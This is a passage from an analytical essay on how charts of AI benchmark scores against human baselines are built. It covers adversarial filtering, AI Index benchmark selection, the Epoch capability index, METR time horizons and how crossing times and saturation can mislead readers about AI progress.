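Benchmarks of easy questions can be built the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on elementary tasks that most people can do. Its designers started with popular social-media posts about models' silly mistakes, added prompts from public lists of failures and from elementary exams, and sorted the 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills. People had already seen models fail at many of these skills, so the test probably overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general.

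### How filtering lowered the start of the HellaSwag line

The effect is easiest to see in HellaSwag, because its designers published scores from before and after the filtering. Each item gives the beginning of a scene or a how-to article and four possible endings, one real and three machine-written. BERT had scored over 86% on the previous version, SWAG, almost matching people. When the designers showed BERT only the endings, it still scored 74.8%, so it had largely learned to recognise machine-written text.

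They built the new test by adversarial filtering, which *HellaSwag* describes in these steps:

1. A language model writes a large supply of wrong endings for each item.
2. The designers split the items at random into two parts and train BERT on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. They test BERT on the other part and replace the wrong endings that it spots easily.
4. They repeat this with a new split and a fresh copy of BERT until its score stops falling.
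5. People remove any wrong endings that seem realistic.

On items from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, BERT scored 70% to 90% before filtering, roughly what it would score on a random sample of such items. Filtering lowered its score to about 35% when the endings were one sentence long, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Guessing gives 25%. The designers chose two sentences as a compromise between making the items hard for models and keeping them easy for people.

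In the finished test, the larger version of BERT scored 45.0% on the WikiHow items and people scored 96.5%, a gap of 51.5 points. If people had scored the same on the unfiltered items, BERT would have been 6.5 to 26.5 points behind, which would mean that filtering made the starting gap about two to eight times as large.

The designers also raised the human score. On items from video captions, people at first chose the right ending only 60% of the time. The designers replaced realistic wrong endings and kept the items on which workers agreed most, and after several rounds the human score was 94%.

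The unfiltered score overstates BERT's ability, because BERT could get many items right from the style of the endings alone. The filtered score is probably a better test of whether it could follow the scene, but the 45% starting point depended on the length of the endings. It would have been lower with one-sentence endings and higher with three-sentence endings, so the designers in effect chose it.

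Filtering against one model can also make a chart show progress that didn't happen. Suppose two equally good models each answer 60% of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the designers keep only the questions the first model missed, the first model scores 0% on the finished test and the second scores 60%. If the second model comes out a few months later, the line rises by 60 points even though AI hasn't improved.

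This doesn't seem to have happened on HellaSwag, because the models of the time shared most of their weaknesses. ESIM+ELMo, an older system, scored 59% on SWAG but 33.3% on HellaSwag. BERT still had the best score, even though the designers had filtered against it. Humanity's Last Exam has some protection too, since its organisers tried each question on several models.

At least three of the twelve lines in the Our World in Data chart (SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and BBH) come from tests whose designers chose questions or tasks that models did poorly on. Other things being equal, these lines should have further to rise to reach the human level.

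### How few tests could make a line

To put a test on one of these charts, the chart maker needs a human score for it. The chart maker also needs results from several dates, which most benchmarks don't have. It also helps if the test is well known.

For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected 3,765 benchmarks for language and images from Papers with Code, the website that Contextual AI also used. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. To study the shapes of the lines, the researchers required at least five record scores spread over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks, about one in six, had enough data.

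Some benchmarks have more than one scoring measure, so the 654 produced 1,079 curves. A clustering program sorted them by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The program first stretched all the curves to the same height, so a curve in the middle row may have levelled off at 95% or at 40%. Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for levelling off: the scores may have reached the ceiling, the technology may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest. The shape of the curve doesn't show which reason applies. The last row matters for anyone choosing lines for a chart, because a test that has shown little progress for years may be about to show rapid gains.

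Researchers also used the tests very unevenly. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. With only 40 datasets, these shares are rough, but they suggest that a test's popularity depends partly on who made it and how they promoted it.

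Ott and colleagues estimate that Papers with Code had about a third of all record results, though they base this on only 14 papers in which they found such a result. So some benchmarks that look abandoned must have had results elsewhere. Even if half of them did, a dozen lines on a chart would still be a tiny and unusually successful sample of benchmarks.

Some abilities have no benchmark. In an earlier study, members of the same team asked which tasks clinicians most wanted AI to take over. Help with documentation and administrative work was among the most urgent needs, but the researchers found no benchmarks for it.

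### What changed between editions of the AI Index

Stanford HAI's selection of benchmarks changes from year to year. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* has nine lines in its human-comparison figure, and the 2025 edition has eight.

| Edition | Lines | Removed since the previous edition | Added since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 | VCR, aNLI, SQuAD 1.1 | GPQA Diamond, MMMU |
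| 2026 | 11 | None | AIME, OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified |

In the 2024 and 2025 editions, Stanford HAI says its team selected one benchmark to represent each task. It doesn't explain how the team chose the tasks.

The most interesting removal is Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), in which a system answers a question about a picture and must also pick the right reason for its answer. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI named it as one of the few tasks where people were still ahead. In July 2024, about six years after the first results, a model matched the human score of 85. Stanford HAI reported this in the text of the next edition but dropped the line from the figure.

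The figure therefore lost one of its slower-rising lines just as that line reached the top. The line would have shown one more success for AI, so removing it did not hide a failure.

 aNLI, where a system picks the likelier explanation for a pair of events, went the other way: it dates from 2019 and AI passed people on it in 2021. The removals don't follow a pattern of keeping the steep lines.

The additions to the figure seem to favor benchmarks on which AI scores were rising quickly. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that the best scores had risen in a single year by 48.9 points on GPQA and 18.8 on MMMU, and from 4.4% to 71.7% on SWE-bench. All three now have a line on the figure. The same edition covered BigCodeBench, a programming test on which the best AI score was 35.5% and the human score was 97%. BigCodeBench was never on the figure, and the 2026 chapter has no section on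 it.

The 2023 AI Index left out some benchmarks because AI had made little progress on them, but most of these were probably tests that AI had nearly solved. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about that year's edition, steering committee member Vanessa Parli said the team had analysed some 50 benchmarks and printed just over 20. On most of them it saw "minimal progress to the point we decided not to include some". Her example was ImageNet, where the best system was already at 91% and gained 0.1 points in 2022.

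The 2024 edition lists 15 benchmarks that the team had dropped from the report, 12 of them with no improvement since 2022. Stanford HAI gives saturation as the main reason, and adds in a footnote that scores can also stall because a problem is hard. Three of the dropped benchmarks, ImageNet, SuperGLUE and the image-question test VQA, are still on the human-comparison figure in 2026. The team no longer updates their lines, which all end above the human level.

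The human score used for a test can also change between editions. For MMMU, Stanford HAI used 82.6% in 2025 and 88.6% in 2026. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2%, which is 95% of the first human score and 88% of the second.

### Measured tasks that are missing from the 2026 figure

The chapter that contains the 2026 figure also covers at least five tests that have a human score but no line:

| Test | What a system has to do | Best AI score | Human score | AI as a share of human |
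|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | Read clocks with hands | 50.6% | 90.7% | 56% |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web browsing and files | 74.5% | 92% | 81% |
| Video-MMMU | Answer questions about educational videos | 66.0% | 74.4% | 89% |
| WebArena | Carry out tasks on websites | 74.3% | 78.2% | 95% |
| LongBench v2 | Answer questions about long documents | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107% |

The printed figure has two lines clearly below the human level, and these tests would add four more. All five tests have clear right answers or outcomes, so Stanford HAI's restriction to tasks that "can be structurally evaluated" doesn't explain why they are missing. WebArena may be missing because OSWorld already represents computer use.

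ClockBench would have been the lowest line by far. Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the scores as 50.1% for AI and 90.1% for people. When models misread a clock, they were typically off by one to three hours, while people were typically off by three minutes. The AI score dates from March 2026, so newer models may well do better.

The Video-MMMU gap is weaker evidence because the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on its leaderboard date from 2024. The top score belongs to a small model, Keye-VL-1.5-8B. AI may have looked worse than people on this test in 2025 mainly because nobody had submitted results for the best systems.

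Other tests in the chapter have no human score, so the figure could not include them. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of household chores for robots, chosen by asking people what they wanted help with. In a 2025 contest, the winning team's system fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% when partly finished tasks earned credit. The robots and homes are simulated, though Stanford HAI's highlights call these "real household tasks". People would presumably manage nearly all such chores in a real home, but without a measured human score, the figure cannot show how far behind robots are.

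### Fast progress without a human line

The charts also leave out some of the fastest gains because they need a human score for comparison. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level computer security tasks, AI systems solved 15% of the tasks without help in 2024 and 93% in early 2026. Stanford HAI reports how long the first people to solve each task took, from two minutes to almost 25 hours, but gives no human success rate.

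Another example is FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. Its problems may take experienced mathematicians hours or days. The best AI score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and Stanford HAI reports 31.3% by the end of that year.

Stanford HAI's graph of Tier 4 has no human line, and it isn't obvious where one should go. Each problem has a known solution, so the human level could be set at 100%, and the best score of 2025 would then be less than a third of that level. But a single mathematician with one day for the whole tier would probably solve very few of the problems, and by that standard AI may have been ahead from the start. A line for Cybench would show another very fast rise, and one for household robots would show a large remaining gap, so the omissions don't clearly make AI look better or worse relative to humans.

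## What is needed to put different benchmarks on one scale

School testing has an older version of the same problem. Children in different grades take different tests, and schools want to know how much they learned from one grade to the next. In *Scaling*, Tong and Kolen (2010) describe two pupils who take a state assessment in different years and each get 20 of 30 questions right. The two may not be equally good, because one year's questions may be harder. A testing agency that adjusted for this might report scores of 14 and 15.

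The agency needs some overlap between the tests to work out the allowance, a process specialists call linking. Moses (2025) lists the usual designs in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. The same pupils can take both tests, different pupils can take tests that share some questions, or two random groups from one population can each take one of the tests.

Suppose two classes each average 60% on their own test, and the tests share ten questions. On those ten, one class averages 50% and the other 80%. The second class is evidently stronger but has the same overall average, so its test must have been harder.

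Tests that differ greatly in difficulty are harder to link. Fifth-graders, for example, may get almost nothing right on an eighth-grade test. Raeder, Andersson and Olsen (2022) faced this problem with Norway's national numeracy tests, which pupils take in grades 5 and 8. They linked the two tests by giving a third test to samples of pupils in grades 6 and 7.

The choice of link can change the results a good deal. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* examined mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 and found that the differences between grades looked much larger when the shared questions came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* compares eight scales built from the same Colorado reading results. The scales differed in how much growth they showed, but on all eight,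 growth slowed in the higher grades.

### Grade equivalents and the human line

American schools often report test scores as grade equivalents. A grade equivalent of 8.4 is the score a typical pupil gets four months into eighth grade. A sixth-grader who gets 8.4 on a sixth-grade mathematics test did as well on that test as a typical eighth-grader would, but hasn't necessarily learned any eighth-grade mathematics. The units also vary in size, because pupils learn more in some years than in others. Going from 2.0 to 3.0 in reading may take much more learning than going from 8.0 to 9.0, so it makes little sense to subtract or average these numbers.

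The idea is as old as intelligence testing. Moses recounts that Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon published a test in 1905 that gave each child an age level based on which tasks the child could do. They called the result "a classification, a hierarchy" rather than a measure like length, but thought it was good enough for practical purposes. Twenty years later, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone put all the questions on one continuous scale and found many at some levels and few at others. The age levels had looked evenly spaced only because they were each one year apart.

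The human line on an AI chart works much like a grade equivalent. It marks the score of a reference group without making the units equal. Grade equivalents at least refer to one kind of person, pupils at successive stages of school, but the human line's reference group changes from one benchmark to another. The line is based partly on medical candidates and partly on guesswork for MMLU, on computer science students for OSWorld, and on a gold medallist for MATH.

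### What the charts lack

The chart formulas use none of the designs that Moses lists. MMLU and OSWorld share no items. Human scores could link the benchmarks if random samples of the same population took every one, but chart makers take each baseline from whichever people that benchmark's designers happened to test.

Developers now run a new model on many benchmarks, so different benchmarks have some AI systems in common. The gap and ratio formulas don't use this overlap, because they calculate each benchmark's score only from results on that benchmark.

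The overlap also doesn't reach back very far. For example, nobody can say how IBM's Switchboard system would have done on MMLU. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the main attempt at linking benchmarks, includes only five of the twelve on the Our World in Data chart: SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU, BBH and GSM8K. The chart's early, slow-rising lines, such as those for MNIST and Switchboard, remain unlinked to the rest.

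### How steady progress becomes an S-shaped line

Linking needs a rule that connects a system's ability to its score. Ho and colleagues use a common one from school testing:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the system's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. When they are equal, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope, a, controls how quickly the score rises with ability past that point. A benchmark whose items are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a system that can do one of them can soon do most of the others.

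Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 50 and a slope of 0.1, and the best system's ability rises by exactly 10 units a year:

| Year | Ability (C) | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | 20 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 30 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 40 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 50 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 60 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 70 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
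| 7 | 80 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 8 | 90 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

The pace never changes, yet the yearly gain in score grows eightfold and then shrinks again. Judged by the scores alone, AI progress would seem to accelerate in the first four years and stall in the last four. Rescaling the scores with the gap or ratio formula doesn't help, because both formulas only shift and stretch them and keep the S shape.

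Real scores show the same flat and steep stretches. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of its capability index, which uses this curve, Claude 3 Opus was about 7 points above Claude 2. On a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam, it scored only two percentage points higher, 5% against 3%. The model o4-mini, at its high setting, was also about 7 points above GPT-4.1, but it scored 82% on the same exam, against 38% for GPT-4.1.

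Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points on the index for WeirdML but about 13 for ARC-AGI. If models gained index points at a steady rate, ARC-AGI scores would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over a third of the time WeirdML scores would take.

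The basic formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that guessing and faulty items can narrow that range.

### How the Epoch index estimates ability and difficulty

Nobody can observe C or D directly, but when one system takes two tests, its scores show how their difficulties compare. Suppose an easy and a hard test each have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which we can set to 0. Model Y scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its ability at 20. It also scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 20. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 30.

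X and Z never took the same test, but they are now on one scale, 30 units apart. The formula also predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy test. Without Y, the two tests could be any distance apart on that scale.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with slopes also unknown. They had 1,324 scores, enough to fill about a fifth of the full table of models and benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

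1. Collect the scores and drop any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.
2. Start by giving every model an ability of 0, and every benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.
3. Use the formula to predict each score in the table, and compare the predictions with the real scores.
4. Adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible, with a mild penalty for extreme values.
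5. Fix the zero point and the size of the unit.

The fit usually takes a few seconds. It doesn't use the models' release dates or how much computing power went into training them, so the method itself doesn't force ability to rise over time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the continuously updated version and now covers 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method to find a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, instead of a single best value. It reports the average and a 90% interval. The entry rule is also stricter. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve contain little information about ability.

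Lack of such information is a particular problem for new benchmarks. When nearly all models score close to zero, the data don't show whether a test is hard or extremely hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. They also point out that the result depends on how people divide up benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

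### Which assumptions fix the scale

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, since only C − D appears in the formula. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. The index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

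These anchors are harmless, but two other assumptions affect the results more. One is that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and ask whether it is close enough to be useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken.

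The index's predictions for individual models can be far off. In Epoch AI's earlier data, two models had nearly the same index value, just over 136, but one scored 22% on the practice AIME and the other 51%. The index is therefore much better at tracking the general level of AI than at predicting one model's score on one test.

The other assumption, that the S-curve has exactly this shape, makes the units equal. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should "in theory" be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. But if someone stretched the upper part of the scale, so that the step from 140 to 150 became 20 units long, and bent the curves to match, the new version would predict every score just as well. *General capability*, an essay on how to chart AI progress, makes this objection by comparing the index to IQ, where a gain from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increment as one from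 85 to 100.

The objection is correct, and it applies to most tests that people take. Moses quotes the measurement theorists Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who wrote in 1968 that they would treat such scales as having equal units anyway and judge them by their usefulness. It is reasonable to treat the Epoch index the same way. Its units come from one simple rule applied to all the benchmarks, whereas a gap score's unit depends on which system and which people took each test.

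Even with the index, readers can't tell whether AI is improving faster in one field than in another. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software, but according to its *Domain-specific ECI*, both are rescaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that a model is stronger in mathematics than expected for its general level, but the rescaling makes the long-run rates of improvement match.

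### Adding people to the scale

On a linked scale, the human baselines for different benchmarks fall at different levels instead of forming one straight line. Suppose people scored 88% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. With Epoch AI's difficulty and slope values, that score corresponds to an ability of about 170 on WeirdML but 155 on ARC-AGI. To give a group of people a single place on the scale, someone would have to test them on several benchmarks and fit their ability in the same way as a model's.

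*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, March 2026) sorts published human baselines into groups and enters each group in the table as if it were another model. It uses the original scale, with WinoGrande at 0.

| Human group | Ability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
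| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5 led with 2.81) |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

These dates apply only to technical and scientific tests. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above domain experts. The model estimates a benchmark's difficulty mostly from AI scores, and researchers had tested ordinary people mainly on common sense, which people find easy and AI found hard, while testing experts mainly on hard science questions. The lab removed eight benchmarks to get a sensible order. The problem shows that people and AI don't find the same things difficult, so one scale can't rank them both on everything.

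The main weakness the lab states is a lack of data, with only two to four scores for most groups. It places top performers on the scale using two numbers, the best human player's score on GeoBench and the MATH medallist's 90%. The medallist's score came from 20 problems of mixed difficulty, but the lab applies it to the test's hardest level. The lab also places the committees using two numbers, and one of them is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, which isn't a test score. The lab's 95% interval for when AI will reach top performers, May 2027 to March 2028, is far too narrow given how uncertain the top performers' position on the scale is.

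A second version, from the end of August 2026, replaces the single scale with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done by agents, and older question-answering tests. It has nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, including two groups of high-school students. On three of the scales, it gives these results:

| Scale | Where the best AI stood in August 2026 | Forecast |
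|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Above every human group | |
| Agent tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027 |

On the older question-answering tests, people still appear to lead, but only because nobody has run the newest models on them.

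This version fits the scores much better than a single scale, but it has even less data relative to what it estimates. Only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and each test-taker's four abilities are estimated from about six scores on average. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit gave different answers. The researchers therefore favored fits in which each new model in a series was better than the last. They also required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, so the ranking of experts above generalists is an assumption rather than a finding.

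Even so, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average humans on abstract puzzles and were about to pass every human group on agent tasks.

The two versions also give different accounts of the past. In the March analysis, AI passed domain experts in 2025, while on the August version's science scale, every model since 2023 is above all the human groups. This is partly because the August version separates science from other skills, and partly because the researchers moved people between groups. The MATH medallist moved from top performer to domain expert, and MMLU's estimated 89.8% moved from domain expert to top high-school performer. "Domain expert" is therefore not yet defined consistently enough to date AI's progress against it.

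### Time as the human reference

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long people take to do a task and treats that time as the task's difficulty. Ho and colleagues describe the resulting measure, the time horizon, as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people two hours, its time horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes them in minutes.

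A time horizon doesn't need a human score for comparison, so a chart of time horizons has no human-level line. Hours are also easier to understand than index points, since an hour is the same length on every task. But the times still depend on which people did the tasks. METR's original tasks were mostly about software, whereas the Epoch index also covers science, common sense and images.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their ability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the others. Ability explained 85% of the variation. In the fitted relation, the time horizon doubles with each rise of about 0.19 units in ability, so when ability rises in a straight line, the length of the tasks models can do grows exponentially.

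## Why newer lines are steeper and whether progress has sped up

The newer lines are steeper because AI systems took less time to reach the human score. According to Meta AI's post *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers needed about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, about six on ImageNet and about one on GLUE. Meta AI concluded that benchmarks were saturating "faster and faster".

These figures are crossing times, the number of years from a benchmark's starting score to the first AI score at or above its human baseline. A crossing time depends on how fast AI improves and how far below the baseline it started, and the charts don't separate the two.

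### One crossing time, several explanations

Suppose someone could measure people and AI systems in the same units of ability. When a test comes out, the best AI system has ability c. If ability grows by r units a year, it is c + rt after t years. AI matches the human level, h, after T years, when c + rT = h. Rearranging gives:

T = (h − c) / r

So a short crossing time can come from fast growth or from a small gap between AI and people at the start. The gaps in this table are invented, but Epoch AI has measured rates of 6 and 14 units a year on its capability index.

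| Situation | Gap at the start (h − c) | Growth per year (r) | Crossing time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 84 | 6 | 14 years |
| New test, much faster progress | 84 | 56 | 1.5 years |
| New test, much smaller gap | 9 | 6 | 1.5 years |
| New test, some of each | 21 | 14 | 1.5 years |

A fall from 14 years to 1.5 could mean that AI now improves more than nine times as fast, or that it improves no faster than before and the designers left a gap of 9 units instead of 84. A gap chart can't distinguish these explanations, because all three new tests start at −1 and reach 0 eighteen months later. The Stanford chart can't either, because it shows the gap in raw points, and the same number of points can be a large or a small step in ability.

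The gap between AI and human scores at a test's release can shrink without any designer intending it. Suppose AI ability is 16 at the start of 2000 and grows by 6 units a year, and that people score 100 on every test. AI then reaches human level on all the tests at the start of 2014, regardless of when they were released. That takes 14 years for a test from the start of 2000, four years for one from the start of 2010, and a year and a half for one from the middle of 2012. Newer tests have steeper lines even though AI improves at a constant rate.

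Benchmark designers have raised the level of human ability they test, from reading handwritten digits to graduate-level science. Many also filter out items that current models get right, which widens the gap between model and human scores. But they don't want the gap to be too wide. Meta AI warned that a test quickly becomes outdated if it is too easy, and that everyone fails it if it is too hard. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on designers' guesses about how much AI will improve in the next few years.

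For recent tests, the Epoch index could help distinguish between the two explanations, since it gives an ability value for the best model at the time each test came out. Someone would still have to place the human level on the same scale. For MNIST and Switchboard, the AI ability value is also missing, because nobody has linked those tests to the newer ones.

### Tests that AI hasn't yet beaten

A chart can also make AI seem to reach the human line sooner on newer tests, because the tests that will take longest haven't been crossed yet. Suppose designers publish ten tests at the end of 2015 and ten more at the end of 2023. In each group, AI takes one year to cross the human line on one test, two years on another, and so on up to ten years, so the two groups are equally hard.

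At the end of 2026, AI has crossed the human level on all ten of the 2015 tests, taking 5.5 years on average. The 2023 tests are only three years old, so AI has crossed it on just the three fastest, after one, two and three years, for an average of 2 years. Comparing the two averages makes crossing look almost three times as fast for the 2023 tests.

The remedy is to count the uncrossed tests too, and to compare the groups at the same age:

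| Age of the tests | Crossed, 2015 group | Crossed, 2023 group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 years | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 years | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 6 years | 6 of 10 | Not yet known |
| 10 years | 10 of 10 | Not yet known |

The apparent speed-up disappears when the analysis includes the seven 2023 tests whose crossing times are known only to exceed three years.

Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each year of follow-up, they calculate the share of cases still being followed that survive that year, then multiply the shares together. Here, 14 of the 20 tests, or 70%, are still uncrossed after three years. Only the seven remaining 2015 tests provide data for the fourth year, and AI crosses one of them. The estimated share still uncrossed after four years is therefore 70% ×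 6/7, or 60%, which is the true figure for both groups.

This works only if someone chooses the tests before seeing the results. Chart makers instead pick well-known tests with plenty of scores, and a test on which AI made no progress for years seldom gets a line. By 2023, Contextual AI could name only one test on its chart, BIG-Bench Hard, where AI was still well behind humans. Including the charts' unfinished lines would change the average a little, but it would still leave out the tests that were never charted.

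### What the published crossing times look like

The next table gives rough crossing times for sixteen tests from the two families of charts, including two that Stanford HAI has dropped. For tests with more than one human score, the table gives crossing times for a lower and a higher score. It omits tests without a measured or stated human score, such as GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Start | Lower or only human score | Higher human score |
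|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1995 | 21 years | 22 years or more |
| MNIST | 1998 | About 18 years | |
| ImageNet | 2009 | About 4 years | About 6 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 25 months | |
| GLUE | 2018 | About 1 year | |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 10 months | |
| VCR | 2018 | About 6 years | |
| aNLI | 2019 | About 2 years | |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 20 months | |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | More than 46 months | |
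| MMLU | 2020 | 0 (crowd workers) | 39 months (expert estimate) |
| MATH | 2021 | 15 months | 42 months |
| BBH | 2022 | 0 (average rater) | More than 20 months (best raters) |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 10 months | 13 months |
| MMMU | 2023 | 10 months | More than 27 months |
| OSWorld | 2024 | More than 20 months | |

"More than" means AI was still below the human score at the last date checked (the end of 2025 for OSWorld). The Switchboard figure starts from a 1995 score because earlier results are hard to compare.

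Almost all the drop in crossing times happened between the three oldest tests and the rest. The seven tests from 2016 to 2019 have a median crossing time of about two years. For the six tests from 2020 onwards, the median is about 10 months using the lower human scores and about 39 months, estimated by survival analysis, using the higher ones. So since 2016 crossing times have either halved or grown by more than half, depending on which people set the human line. Six or seven tests are too few for a precise median, but the table doesn't show that crossing times are still steadily shrinking.

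In their 2023 post, the chart makers at Contextual AI similarly found that the curves of the language-model era were slightly less steep. They mentioned that models were now tested with few or no worked examples, and that researchers had built much harder tests after models passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE. Both changes lower the first score and so widen the initial gap with human performance.

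The same post says that models passed the human score on SuperGLUE even faster than on GLUE, which doesn't fit the dates. The SuperGLUE paper came out in May 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score in January 2021. Google's T5 had come within a point of that score in late 2019, so it's understandable that progress seemed faster.

Constant crossing times, meaning that AI takes about as long to reach human level on newer benchmarks as on older ones, aren't evidence against acceleration either. If AI improves twice as fast but designers make the initial gap between AI and human performance twice as wide, the crossing time stays the same. Designers who want a test to last a few years will tend to produce this result unintentionally.

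### One model can cross many lines

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which passed the gold medallist's score on MATH, the score of the people OpenAI had recruited to take GPQA Diamond, and the lowest of the three human scores on MMMU. All three results had the same cause, which was that OpenAI had found a way to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. They should therefore not be counted as separate evidence that AI is speeding up, though they look that way on a chart.

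The steep lines for the language tests of the late 2010s also share a cause. BERT and its successors were trained first on large amounts of general text and then on each benchmark's own examples. Models trained this way passed the human scores on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE over a span of about two years.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap matters. If n measurements all have the same variability and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

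n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 12 lines and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.8. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between crossing times, but the true correlation is unlikely to be small. When Ho and colleagues gave each model a single ability number, that number explained on average about four-fifths of the differences between models on a test.

When a model passes human performance on many benchmarks at once, it shows that the improvement was broad. A model that passes people in mathematics, science and image questions is more impressive than three models that each pass people in one of those areas. But simultaneous crossings are much weaker evidence of whether the next such improvement will come sooner, because all of o1's crossings count as a single improvement.

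### Do newer tests wear out sooner?

A test can also stop being useful because the best models tie on it, whether or not there is a human line to compare them with. Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmark properties associated with such ties, using a saturation index that measures how close the top five models' scores are. They searched 61 evaluation reports from large AI developers, kept benchmarks that at least five reports used, and added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. The resulting 60 text-only benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

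Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rises from 0.51 for the youngest group to 0.60 for the oldest, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless call age one of the two most consistent predictors, because it still predicts saturation in a regression that includes the other properties.

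The study is a single snapshot, so it can't show how saturated the older tests were when they were two years old. The 42.9% therefore doesn't prove that new tests saturate almost immediately. The study also leaves out tests that developers had stopped reporting, and developers may stop reporting a test when the top models tie on it. The older tests that remain are probably the ones that were slower to saturate, which would make the difference between old and new tests look smaller than it is.

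A tie between top models doesn't necessarily mean they did well, either. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to different kinds of tests. The best scores were nearly perfect on highly saturated mathematics tests, but on most writing tests the top models tied well below full marks, perhaps because judges of writing disagree about what a good answer is. AI may therefore have stalled on some of the young saturated benchmarks.

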